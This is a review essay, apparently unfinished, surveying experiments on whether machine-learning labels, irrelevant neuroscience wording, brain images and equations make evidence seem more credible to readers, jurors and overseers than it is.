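# Does a Machine-Learning Label Make Evidence Seem More Credible Than It Is?

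## What unwarranted credibility is and how experiments detect it

Unwarranted credibility is belief in a piece of evidence beyond what its quality and its source's track record justify. Researchers study it by changing a feature that doesn't affect quality, such as the wording of a claim, a picture beside it or its author's name, and checking whether people's judgments change too. The question matters most for overseers, meaning the regulators, safety reviewers, officials, judges and jurors who must assess evidence before a decision. But most of the experiments recruited students or members of the public, so applying their results to overseers usually requires an inference.

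Suppose two reviewers at one agency receive the same finding that a chemical plant's control system is likely to fail under heavy load. One copy credits the finding to an engineer and the other to a machine-learning model, but the copies are otherwise identical. If the reviewer whose copy credits the model is more convinced, the credit line may be the reason, or that reviewer may be easier to convince. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to assign the credit lines at random to many reviewers.

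Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran nearly this comparison with 265 physicians, who read chest X-rays alongside written diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the study attributed it to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, in half of the design and to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson, in the other half. The study described both as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI name, so a machine-learning label can reduce a finding's credibility as well as increase it. The 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine showed no significant difference.

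### When a label is real evidence

A label can give readers good reason to change their beliefs if it reliably indicates accuracy. If machine-learning models of a certain kind have been right more often than engineers, knowing that such a model produced a finding helps readers judge it. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports an experiment in which badges showing the credibility of a claim's source raised people's belief in true claims and lowered it in false ones.

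*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a causal test for whether trust in a system is warranted. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so that making the system worse would, in principle, reduce the trust. A person's trust in a good system can therefore be at the right level but still unwarranted, if the reasons for it are unrelated to how well the system works. Unwarranted credibility is narrower, since the belief must also be too strong.

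Some arithmetic shows how strong is too strong. Suppose a test flags 90% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones, and that a reviewer, before seeing any result, gives a system a 50% chance of being unsafe. Among 200 such systems the test would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 30 of the 100 safe ones. Of the 120 flagged systems, 90 are unsafe, or 75%. The same answer comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

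likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or 75%

Now suppose the report adds that the test "uses machine learning", and a reader doubles the ratio to 6 because of those words. The odds become 6 to 1, and the reader's belief rises to about 86%. With a 90% detection rate, that figure would be right only if the test flagged 15% of safe systems, half the true rate. A reader with good grounds for thinking that machine-learning tests of this type have a 15% false-alarm rate would be justified in believing 86%, at least until they learned of the measured 30%. A reader who already knows the 30% figure has no justification for raising their belief because of the label. A reader can also make the opposite error by halving the ratio because of the label, which gives a belief of 60%.

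The harm from the extra weight depends on how common unsafe systems are. If only one system in ten is unsafe, a flag should raise the reviewer's belief that a system is unsafe from 10% to 25%, but the doubled likelihood ratio raises it to 40%.

Few experiments allow such a clean calculation, because participants bring their own views about the source. A radiologist who has watched commercial software miss fractures may reasonably doubt a claim that CHEST-AI performs as well as experts. The lower ratings that Gaube and colleagues found are a label effect, a change in judgment that the label caused, but whether the change was unjustified cannot be determined from their data.

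### The two-by-two design

One way around this difficulty is to vary the quality of the evidence as well as the irrelevant feature. The standard design has four versions of each item, with good or bad evidence and with or without the feature. Deena Weisberg and colleagues popularized this design in 2008, using irrelevant neuroscience as the feature. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reused their materials. One item concerns the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gives a cause, which is that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad explanation restates the finding that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The other two versions begin with a sentence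 about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry that adds nothing to either explanation.

These experiments detect unwarranted credibility only if the added material is irrelevant. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, explain that the neuroscience in the original items only redescribed the phenomenon in brain terms, and that expert neuroscientists agreed it did not explain why the phenomenon happened. They also acknowledge the criticism that the extra words may have improved the explanations in some way the experts overlooked.

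Comparing the four versions shows whether the feature raises ratings overall and whether it changes discrimination, meaning how well people tell good evidence from bad. If every rating rises by one point, the gap between good and bad explanations stays the same, and anyone choosing between two explanations would still choose correctly. If only the ratings of bad explanations rise, the gap narrows. Väth and colleagues' classroom data tentatively suggest a narrowing. In that study, 887 students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. Without the brain sentence, the good explanation averaged 0.83 and the bad one −0.04, a gap of 0.87. With it, the averages were 0.28 and 0.07, a gap of 0.21. However, this was a single item, and the results varied a good deal from year to year. In the same team's online study, with 18 items and 430 participants, the irrelevant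 neuroscience did not significantly change the gap.

For yes-or-no judgments, researchers borrow a method from the study of perception called signal detection theory. It turns two rates, how often a judge accepts sound evidence (H) and how often the judge accepts flawed evidence (F), into two scores:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve. The first score, d′, measures discrimination. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the judge requires before accepting. A negative c means the judge accepts readily. The invented figures below, for a reviewer who sees equal numbers of sound and flawed reports, show why both scores are needed.

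| | Accepts sound reports | Accepts flawed reports | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Label lowers the bar | 90% | 34% | 78% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Label blurs the difference | 80% | 34% | 73% | 1.25 | −0.21 |

When the label leads the reviewer to require less evidence, accuracy hardly changes, but the reviewer passes 34 flawed reports in a hundred instead of 20. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar pattern among 290 people solving word puzzles. Those who received recommendations from a simulated AI system needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those who worked alone, but overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion was no steadier.

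A lower bar for accepting evidence is not always harmful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice, and finds that a general readiness to accept it improves results when the system is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. So a rise in all ratings has to be judged against the source's record. Losing the ability to tell good evidence from bad is much harder to defend, because nothing about the source could make that useful.

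Added material can also make judges less accepting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check recommendations, and attached increasingly detailed accounts of how each recommendation had supposedly been verified. The models still caught at least 99% of the errors, but the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations at the most detailed level, up from 58% with no account. People may respond differently from language models.

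### Reading the results

Studies use different rating scales, so reviewers compare them by effect size, which is the difference between two conditions in units of standard deviation. It is written d, or g after a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 puts the average person in one condition above about 62% of people in the other, and a d of 1.1 puts them above about 86%. A single average of how credible people found the news would hide both how well they told true news from false and how far they leaned towards scepticism in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgments by 194,438 participants, reports the two separately, with large discernment (d = 1.12) and a modest lean towards scepticism (d = 0.32).

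Effect sizes also depend on whether each person sees one condition (a between-subjects design) or all of them (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design needs fewer participants because each acts as their own control, but it lets them notice what is changing. Gaube and colleagues therefore showed each physician advice from only one source, since doctors who saw both might have deliberately adjusted their ratings to fit their existing attitudes towards AI. They varied accuracy within subjects, giving each physician accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two. Real overseers often see a report under only one label, so the between-subjects comparison is probably closer to their situation.

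Comparing a d from one design with a d from the other takes care, because d depends on which spread the difference is divided by. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong half the time. They agreed with the guidance on about 30 faces out of 40 when it was correct and about 17 when it was incorrect. The paper reports this difference as d = 1.73, which matches dividing by the spread of participants' difference scores. Dividing by the ordinary spread of scores between people would give about 2.4 from the same data.

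The result also depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. A label can affect people's satisfaction with an explanation, their belief in a claim or a decision based on it without affecting the other two. Weisberg and colleagues note that people's sense of having understood something often doesn't match the accuracy of the explanation. In Gaube's study, radiologists gave advice lower ratings when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final diagnoses. The earlier arithmetic, in which a label moves a reviewer's estimate that a system is unsafe from 75% to 86%, suggests one way this can happen. That unwarranted shift changes the decision if the agency halts systems above an 80% chance of being unsafe, but not if the threshold is 60%. Measuring only ratings can therefore overstate the practical harm, while measuring only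 decisions can miss a distortion that would cause harm at another threshold.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two better-known biases can look like label effects, so it is worth distinguishing them clearly. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, examined ten earlier reviews and found the terminology inconsistent, with "over-reliance" sometimes meaning a cause and sometimes a result.

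Automation bias is accepting a machine's output while paying too little attention to contrary information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition, which covers omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a case in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Among the inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

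That fall measures deference to a wrong suggestion, but not how much of the deference the word "AI" produced, because a wrong suggestion from a respected colleague might have done the same. Isolating the label's effect requires a comparison group that receives identical advice attributed to a human, and two of the studies above had one. Gaube's physicians did significantly worse with inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a human. Pearson and colleagues' participants followed wrong guidance on 17.9 faces out of 40 when it was labelled as AI and 16.7 when it was labelled as human, and the label had no significant effect on overall agreement, d′ or c. Neither experiment found that an AI label made people follow more bad advice.

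Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring information that supports what one already believes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a clinician who attaches too much significance to evidence for a presumed diagnosis and ignores the evidence against it. This bias can occur without a machine-learning label, and its direction depends on what the judge already believes. A reviewer who already thinks a plant is dangerous will welcome an alarming finding whether it comes from an engineer or a model. Confirmation bias can combine with a label effect if a reviewer cites "machine learning" as a reason to accept welcome results and "black box" as a reason to dismiss unwelcome ones. An experiment that does not record prior beliefs would average these reactions and might show no label effect.

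### Four features to test

Experimenters have added features to evidence that differ in what a sensible reader could learn from them. Added text, such as the sentence about frontal lobes, makes a claim sound more scientific without supporting it. Added images or notation, such as a brain scan, a graph or an equation, may do the same with hardly any words. Both are technical framing, and when they are irrelevant, they should not change a reader's belief in the claim.

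A named algorithmic source is different because it invites readers to think about its track record, and the correct adjustment depends on that record. The exact term also matters. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) compared ten terms for automated decision systems among 397 laypeople, who associated "machine learning" with less competence than "artificial intelligence". However, the term made no significant difference when the same people rated how well a system would do at 13 tasks compared with a human. In a second study, 622 people rated their trust in systems described with one of six machine terms. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" the most for evaluating employees and the least for assigning them work. Results for "algorithm" may therefore not apply to "machine learning".

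When a report names an AI as its author, readers learn what wrote the text but not who did the analysis or whether anyone checked it. They may take "written by AI" to mean anything from an AI polishing the grammar to an AI producing the whole report.

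## Irrelevant neuroscience in written explanations

Most research on technical framing in text starts from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2008 paper in which Deena Weisberg and four colleagues reported three experiments. Their two-by-two design covered 18 psychological findings, and participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. One item, on the curse of knowledge, described people reading a list of facts that about half the population knows. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of others knew it too.

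The team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. Each novice and expert read good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. The class was too small to divide, so every student read good and bad explanations both with and without neuroscience. According to Väth and colleagues, who later repeated the study in modified form, all three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The neuroscience raised ratings of the bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts. Experts who saw the neuroscience found good explanations less satisfying than experts who didn't.

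The neuroscience therefore narrowed the gap between non-experts' ratings of good and bad explanations, so they discriminated less between the two. Most of the later experiments described below found a milder effect, in which ratings rose for good and bad explanations alike.

### Length, sentence structure and jargon

The neuroscience versions in 2008 were longer than the plain ones, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two features by padding the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimming the neuroscience ones, to create long and short versions of each. Their participants were undergraduates and paid online workers, 381 according to the method section and 322 according to the abstract. Both length and neuroscience raised the average ratings,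 which were 0.34 for long explanations and 0.12 for short ones, and 0.34 with neuroscience and 0.11 without it. The neuroscience effect was about an eighth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was nearly 1.8. The difference between good and bad explanations was about three times as large as the neuroscience effect, with average ratings of 0.58 and −0.13. The statistical model that best fitted the data included no interaction between neuroscience and quality.

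*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) raised a subtler objection to the 2008 materials. The plain version of the bad curse-of-knowledge explanation said in a single sentence that the curse happens because people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which is easy to recognize as circular. In the neuroscience version, the "because" clause cited the frontal lobes instead, and the restatement came in a separate sentence. Readers may have missed the circularity just because this sentence structure made it harder to notice.

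Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left each explanation intact and put the irrelevant neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end. Among 91 students, the added sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and circular explanations. A brain image beside the text added only another 0.05 points. The 0.88-point increase is evidence against a suggestion by Weisberg and colleagues that readers dismiss irrelevant neuroscience more easily when it stands in its own sentence.

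The effect doesn't seem to depend on jargon either. In another of the 2015 experiments, Weisberg and colleagues gave some participants explanations with plain phrases such as "brain scans" and others explanations with terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The jargon made no significant difference. Both kinds of explanation together averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. However, the −0.03 came from participants in the length experiment, so that comparison was not randomized.

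Neuroscience that raises all ratings equally can still distort a comparison when only one explanation includes it. Weisberg and colleagues also showed some 260 people a good and a bad explanation together and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good explanation on 63.5% of trials when neither mentioned the brain, on 72.0% when both did, and on 51.7% when only the bad one did. Most of this drop came from the undergraduates. Online workers' responses to these mixed pairs did not differ significantly from their responses to pairs without neuroscience.

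Some participants' written reasons suggest that they treated mentions of the brain as a sign of quality. One preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". An overseer choosing between a plainly written analysis and one full of technical wording makes a similar comparison, although professionals reading whole reports may behave differently from students reading a few sentences.

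### Why the brain in particular

Neuroscience might impress people because it is a prestigious science. If so, a sentence from any admired science should impress them about as much. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this in three further experiments, using irrelevant sentences from neuroscience, social science or "hard" sciences such as genetics, physics, mathematics and computer science. The table shows the differences in average rating on the seven-point scale for all four of their experiments.

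| Added sentence | 91 students | 90 students | 96 students | 108 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience compared with nothing | 0.88 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Social science compared with nothing | – | 0.18 | – | – |
| Neuroscience compared with social science | – | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Neuroscience compared with hard science | – | – | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Hard science compared with social science | – | – | 0.20 | −0.07 |

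The 0.18 and the −0.07 were not statistically significant. The social-science sentences were about as long as the neuroscience ones, so the second experiment is further evidence that length alone does not produce the effect. Prestige does not explain the results well either. The students admired neuroscience most, but they also admired the natural sciences more than the social sciences, and hard-science sentences did little or no better than social-science ones. The quality of the added sentences does not seem to explain the results, because 39 other students who judged them on their own rated the hard-science ones at least as highly as the neuroscience ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, which makes neuroscience, unlike physics, seem relevant to a psychological question.

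The hard-science sentences were the closest these experiments came to computational framing. One mentioned computational scientists who had used spectrograms to analyse pictures of faces and places. But the researchers averaged the results for such sentences with those for sentences about genes and physics, and they never compared explanations containing hard-science sentences with plain explanations. Their results therefore can't show whether computational wording makes a plain explanation more appealing.

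Alternatively, people may like what philosophers call reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, whatever the science. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ranked six sciences from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They then wrote versions of explanations that added irrelevant information from the next level down. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that males defend their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one said little more than that males bob their heads in the mating season. The reductive versions of both added that aggression is associated with raised testosterone.

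Across all six sciences, 259 people rated the reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the non-reductive ones 1.04. Within individual sciences, the preference for reductive explanations was statistically significant only for psychology with added neuroscience, and marginal for four others. In social science, people rated explanations with added psychology lower on average (0.90) than those without it (1.13).

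This general preference has not replicated well. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to find it with similar and sometimes identical materials. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists another failure, by a student project. That project is weak evidence, though, because its participants did not significantly prefer good explanations to bad ones either.

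Some independent evidence suggests that people see neuroscience as relevant to psychology. In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues gave 82 people descriptions of scientific findings without explanations and asked which research methods could help explain them. People generally chose methods from the same field as the finding or from the next more basic field, and this was especially clear for neuroscience methods and psychological findings. That choice is sensible because brain activity underlies thought, but it is a mistake to credit an explanation for mentioning a relevant science when the mention explains nothing. Wording about machine learning might similarly add most credibility where readers already consider machine learning the right tool for the question, but none of these experiments tested that.

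### Satisfaction, agreement and verdicts

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 non-expert participants. The experiments used text, brain images or both. The average effect size was g = 0.25 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.31).

That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experiments varied far more. The prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. Irrelevant neuroscience could therefore have no effect in some settings, or a slightly negative one. An estimated 87.2% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance (I²). The average may also be too high, because there were signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished. Without eight outlying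 results, the average fell to 0.20.

The effect varied partly with what the experimenters measured. In experiments where each person saw only one version, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28, but raised agreement with the claim by only 0.09. Results from mock trials included some strong effects and several null ones.

Bennett and McLaughlin suggest that satisfaction is partly an emotional reaction to the material, while agreement requires a judgment about whether the claim is true. In one experiment they reviewed, neuroscience raised readers' sense of having understood an article by d = 0.94 but did not help them find the flaw in the study it described. Some of the satisfaction experiments also did not test whether participants believed the findings. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, for example, told their students that the findings came from "solid,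 replicable research" and asked only about the explanations.

Verdicts and sentences are also harder to interpret because evidence of a brain abnormality can make a defendant seem both less to blame and more dangerous to a juror, and the two reactions can cancel out.

The contrast between satisfaction and agreement is plausible but not firmly established. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed it only after seeing the data. Eleven of the 18 experiments on agreement came from one line of research on brain images, which have weaker effects than text. The other seven produced small effects too, between −0.08 and 0.12. If the contrast is real, a reviewer who finds a technical explanation satisfying may be barely more willing to accept its conclusion. The satisfaction could still do harm if it led the reviewer to stop asking questions, but rating scales don't measure whether reviewers do so.

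Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they rate neuroscience evidence. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave about 300 Americans newspaper articles about invented brain-scan studies, one on whether the death penalty deters crime and another on whether fetuses feel pain. People who opposed the death penalty rated the neuroscience highly when the study found no deterrent effect and poorly when it found one. Supporters did the reverse, and ratings of the fetal-pain article followed views on abortion in the same way. The neuroscience did not override confirmation bias, but the experiments can't show what it added because every participant read about brain scans.

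### Expertise

The 2008 experiments compared only three groups, but they suggested that expertise protects people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Väth and colleagues sorted 430 online participants into six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and the effect weakened as expertise rose (p < 0.001).

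In their final model, good explanations raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.70 compared with bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the log-odds by about 0.70 for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma and by 0.09 for people with a natural-science degree, but lowered them by 0.22 for people with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. For the first group, an irrelevant sentence about the brain therefore raised ratings about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. These values are approximate because the model assumes that the effect changes linearly with level of qualification.

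The gap between ratings of good and bad explanations did not grow significantly with expertise, and some experts gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only restated the finding. Only 84 participants were at the top two levels of expertise, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Other research has found that experts are better at telling good explanations from bad ones. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, compared with 0.89 and 0.20 among all participants in their own online study.

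Their classroom study suggests another way that people with some scientific training can become worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. The students, who were taking biology or biochemistry degrees, rated the good explanation 0.87 higher than the bad one without the brain sentence, but only 0.21 higher with it. Most of this change came from the good explanation, whose rating fell by 0.55 when the sentence was included, while the bad one's rose by only 0.11. The 2008 experts also gave good explanations lower ratings when they contained neuroscience. If the students were simply penalising padding, however, they should have marked down the bad explanation as well.

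This single item is weak evidence because Väth and colleagues reported the classroom averages without fitting a statistical model. They also found that the pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings. In their online study, items differed from each other about as much as good explanations differed from bad ones. Still, a reviewer who reacted as these students did would undervalue sound work because of unnecessary technical wording, which is a different error from being persuaded by such wording.

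General reasoning ability seems to offer little protection against irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students tests of logic and reflective thinking. In three of the four experiments, students who scored higher on at least some of the tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but in all four the neuroscience swayed them almost as much as it swayed other students. A little knowledge of the subject may not help either. The 22 neuroscience students in the 2008 study were more attracted to the irrelevant material than the novices were. But these students saw explanations both with and without it, and experiments designed that way tend to produce larger effects.

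Experts' protection may be limited to their own subject. Bennett and McLaughlin conclude this from the 2019 study, in which scientists from other fields still preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience. If the same holds for other kinds of technical framing, a chemical engineer reviewing a plant's safety might discount irrelevant chemistry but still be swayed by irrelevant machine learning.

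## Brain images, graphs and equations

The best-known evidence that a picture can make a claim seem more credible concerns brain scans, but it weakened considerably when other researchers tried to reproduce it.

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, reported three experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 156 students each read three invented news articles about brain research, one with a coloured brain scan, one with a bar graph of the same results and one with no picture. Every article included a conclusion that its data did not support. In one, the conclusion was that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The students rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They rated articles with a brain scan highest, and rated those with a bar graph no higher than those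 with no picture.

The scans might have impressed students just by being colourful and complicated. To test this, the second experiment gave 128 students one article with a scan and another with a topographical map, which showed brain activity in equally complex colours but was harder to recognize as a brain. Students again favoured the article with the scan, though narrowly. The difference (t = 1.85) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction.

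In the third experiment, 108 students were given a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", either with a brain scan or without one. Students who saw the scan agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, although they did not rate the headline as a better summary. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

McCabe and Castel wrote that the effect was not large, but later writers were less careful. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, quote an education journal that restated the finding as a claim that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe statements, though McCabe and Castel had tested neither group.

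### Failed replications

*Persuasive images in popular science* (Gruber and Dickerson, 2012) was one of the first published attempts to repeat the finding. It gave each of 183 undergraduates one of four versions of a news article and found no significant differences in ratings between the versions. This alone is weak evidence against the effect, because an experiment with about 46 readers per version has only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.40, the largest that McCabe and Castel reported.

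Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, tested 988 people in three online experiments. All three compared brain scans with stock photographs, and two also included bar charts. In the first, 180 people rated short descriptions of invented studies on 100-point scales. Their average rating of the scientific reasoning was 77.6 with a scan, 71.8 with a photograph and 74.6 with a chart, but these differences were not significant. The scans made the research seem more interesting (78.1, against 70.4 for photographs and 69.7 for charts), but this advantage disappeared in the two larger experiments, which used real news stories on topics such as love and bullying. In the largest, with 614 people, average agreement with the articles' conclusions on a five-point scale was 3.72 with scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with charts.

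Hook and Farah also tested a popular explanation for the supposed appeal of brain scans, which is that people think of the mind as separate from the body and are amazed to see it at work in the brain. Participants who thought of the mind this way reacted to the scans no differently from those who didn't. Every article came with some kind of picture, so the experiments could not compare articles that had a scan with articles that had no picture. None of the articles contained reasoning errors, so the experiments also could not show whether a scan makes a bad argument more convincing.

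The most precise estimate comes from Michael and colleagues, who repeated the BBC article experiment ten times with 1,971 people, including online workers, university students, high school students and members of the public. They pooled their results with McCabe and Castel's original data. The scan raised agreement by an estimated 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% CI 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. Ratings in most of the ten experiments had a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points, so the pooled effect is about a tenth of a standard deviation. Only one of the ten experiments found a statistically significant effect, and it was one of the smallest, with 68 people. The scan may have a slight effect, but even the top of the interval is about half the original estimate.

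Michael and colleagues also repeated Weisberg's test of whether neuroscience wording makes bad explanations more satisfying, to check whether readers had grown more sceptical of neuroscience after 2008. When they combined five new experiments with the original, the wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% CI 0.23 to 0.57), so people had not become immune to it. Bennett and McLaughlin's later meta-analysis likewise found weaker effects for images than for text. Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why images had little effect, which they did not test. The BBC article may already have contained so much neuroscience that a picture added little. Pictures also help people most when they connect with something people already know, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does, and a scan of the frontal lobes may mean little to most readers.

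### Pictures that carry real information

The original comparison between scans and bar graphs also has a problem, because the scan in the article about television and arithmetic gave readers some information that the graph did not. McCabe and Castel had described their pictures as "informationally equivalent", meaning that readers could infer the same facts from each. The bar graph showed only how much activity each task produced in the temporal lobe as a whole. The scan also showed the location and shape of the active areas within the lobe, which looked similar for the two tasks. Since the article's argument depended on that similarity, the scan supported it more than the graph did. The topographical map in the second experiment was also less detailed than a scan.

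Readers who found the argument slightly more convincing with a scan may therefore have been responding sensibly to extra evidence. But the extra detail supports only the premise that the two tasks use the same part of the brain, so it could justify a slightly higher rating of the reasoning but not much more belief that television improves anyone's mathematics. This defence of readers is also weaker for the BBC article, where the question was whether people agreed that brain scans can detect lies.

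The same difficulty would affect experiments on the figures in a technical report. A plot of a machine-learning model's errors usually contains data that the surrounding text leaves out, and a reviewer should give those data some weight. To isolate the effect of the plot's appearance, an experimenter would have to include all the plotted data in the text-only version.

### Seeing reports side by side

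Some later results suggest that brain images can influence people who see them next to other graphics. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, ran four experiments that repeated or adapted some of the 2008 studies and found no effect of brain images. In a fifth, laypeople compared brain images directly with other graphics of neurological data, and the brain images did bias their judgments. Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, write that early studies found the bias, a second group repeatedly failed to find it, and newer studies found it again under certain circumstances.

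This explanation fits the designs of the earlier experiments fairly well. In McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, each student saw articles with different kinds of picture and could compare them. Gruber and Dickerson, Hook and Farah, and Michael and colleagues all showed each person only one kind. But the explanation can't account for the original result with the BBC article, because those students also saw only one version.

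Direct comparison might matter because a reader who can't decide between two reports uses the picture to choose. Alternatively, participants who see several kinds of picture may guess the experiment's purpose and respond accordingly. The first explanation would matter to an overseer choosing between competing analyses, and it resembles Weisberg's finding that people chose good explanations less often when only the bad one mentioned the brain. But the evidence for it is thin. Hook and Farah describe a 2011 study in which people judged research illustrated with five kinds of brain image. Three-dimensional images appeared to make the research more credible, but the result was significant only without a correction for the number of comparisons.

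### Brain images shown to mock jurors

Some of the early concern about brain images came from their use in court, where defence lawyers present scans to argue that a client could not control their actions or form an intention to harm. Researchers study the effect of these images on mock jurors, participants asked to imagine themselves on a jury. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) is a review of these experiments. Eleven of the experiments it reviewed compared expert testimony about the defendant's brain with and without images. They had about 5,800 participants in total, including some in conditions outside this comparison. Adding images did not significantly change verdicts or sentences in any of the eleven.

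Studies that appeared to show a strong effect often compared people who received both scans and testimony with people who received no brain evidence. In a 2008 experiment by Gurley and Marcus, mock jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty after experts presented scans showing damage to the prefrontal cortex. But the experts also explained that the damage probably made it harder for the defendant to control his impulses. That explanation alone could have produced the difference, and it may have been a good reason for leniency.

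Greene and Cahill (2012) tested the effects of testimony and brain images separately. They had 208 mock jurors choose between death and life in prison for a man convicted of murdering his cellmate. When the prosecution's expert had described the man as highly dangerous, jurors who heard testimony about tests suggesting frontal brain damage were 12 times less likely to choose death, according to Aono and colleagues. Adding brain scans made no significant further difference.

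Four experiments that Schweitzer and others published in 2011 gave a more confusing result. In the pooled data, expert testimony with images significantly reduced guilty verdicts compared with a control condition with no expert testimony, while testimony without images did not. A direct comparison of the two kinds of testimony found no significant difference, so the results don't establish that the images had an effect. Two results that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

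Images may attract attention without changing decisions. In Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues' *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias* (2013), laypeople attended differently to a scan of a defendant's brain than to a bar graph of brain activity, but their judgments showed no sign of a bias towards the scan. The experiment had only 73 participants, so it would have missed a modest bias.

Findings about mock jurors apply better to real jurors than to most other overseers, because real jurors are usually laypeople too. But mock jurors decide invented cases, in which nobody's freedom is at stake.

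### A meaningless equation

Equations differ from brain scans because many readers can't tell whether an equation makes sense. Eriksson (2012) tested this in *The nonsense math effect* with 200 American adults who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there sometimes used mathematics to make papers look impressive.

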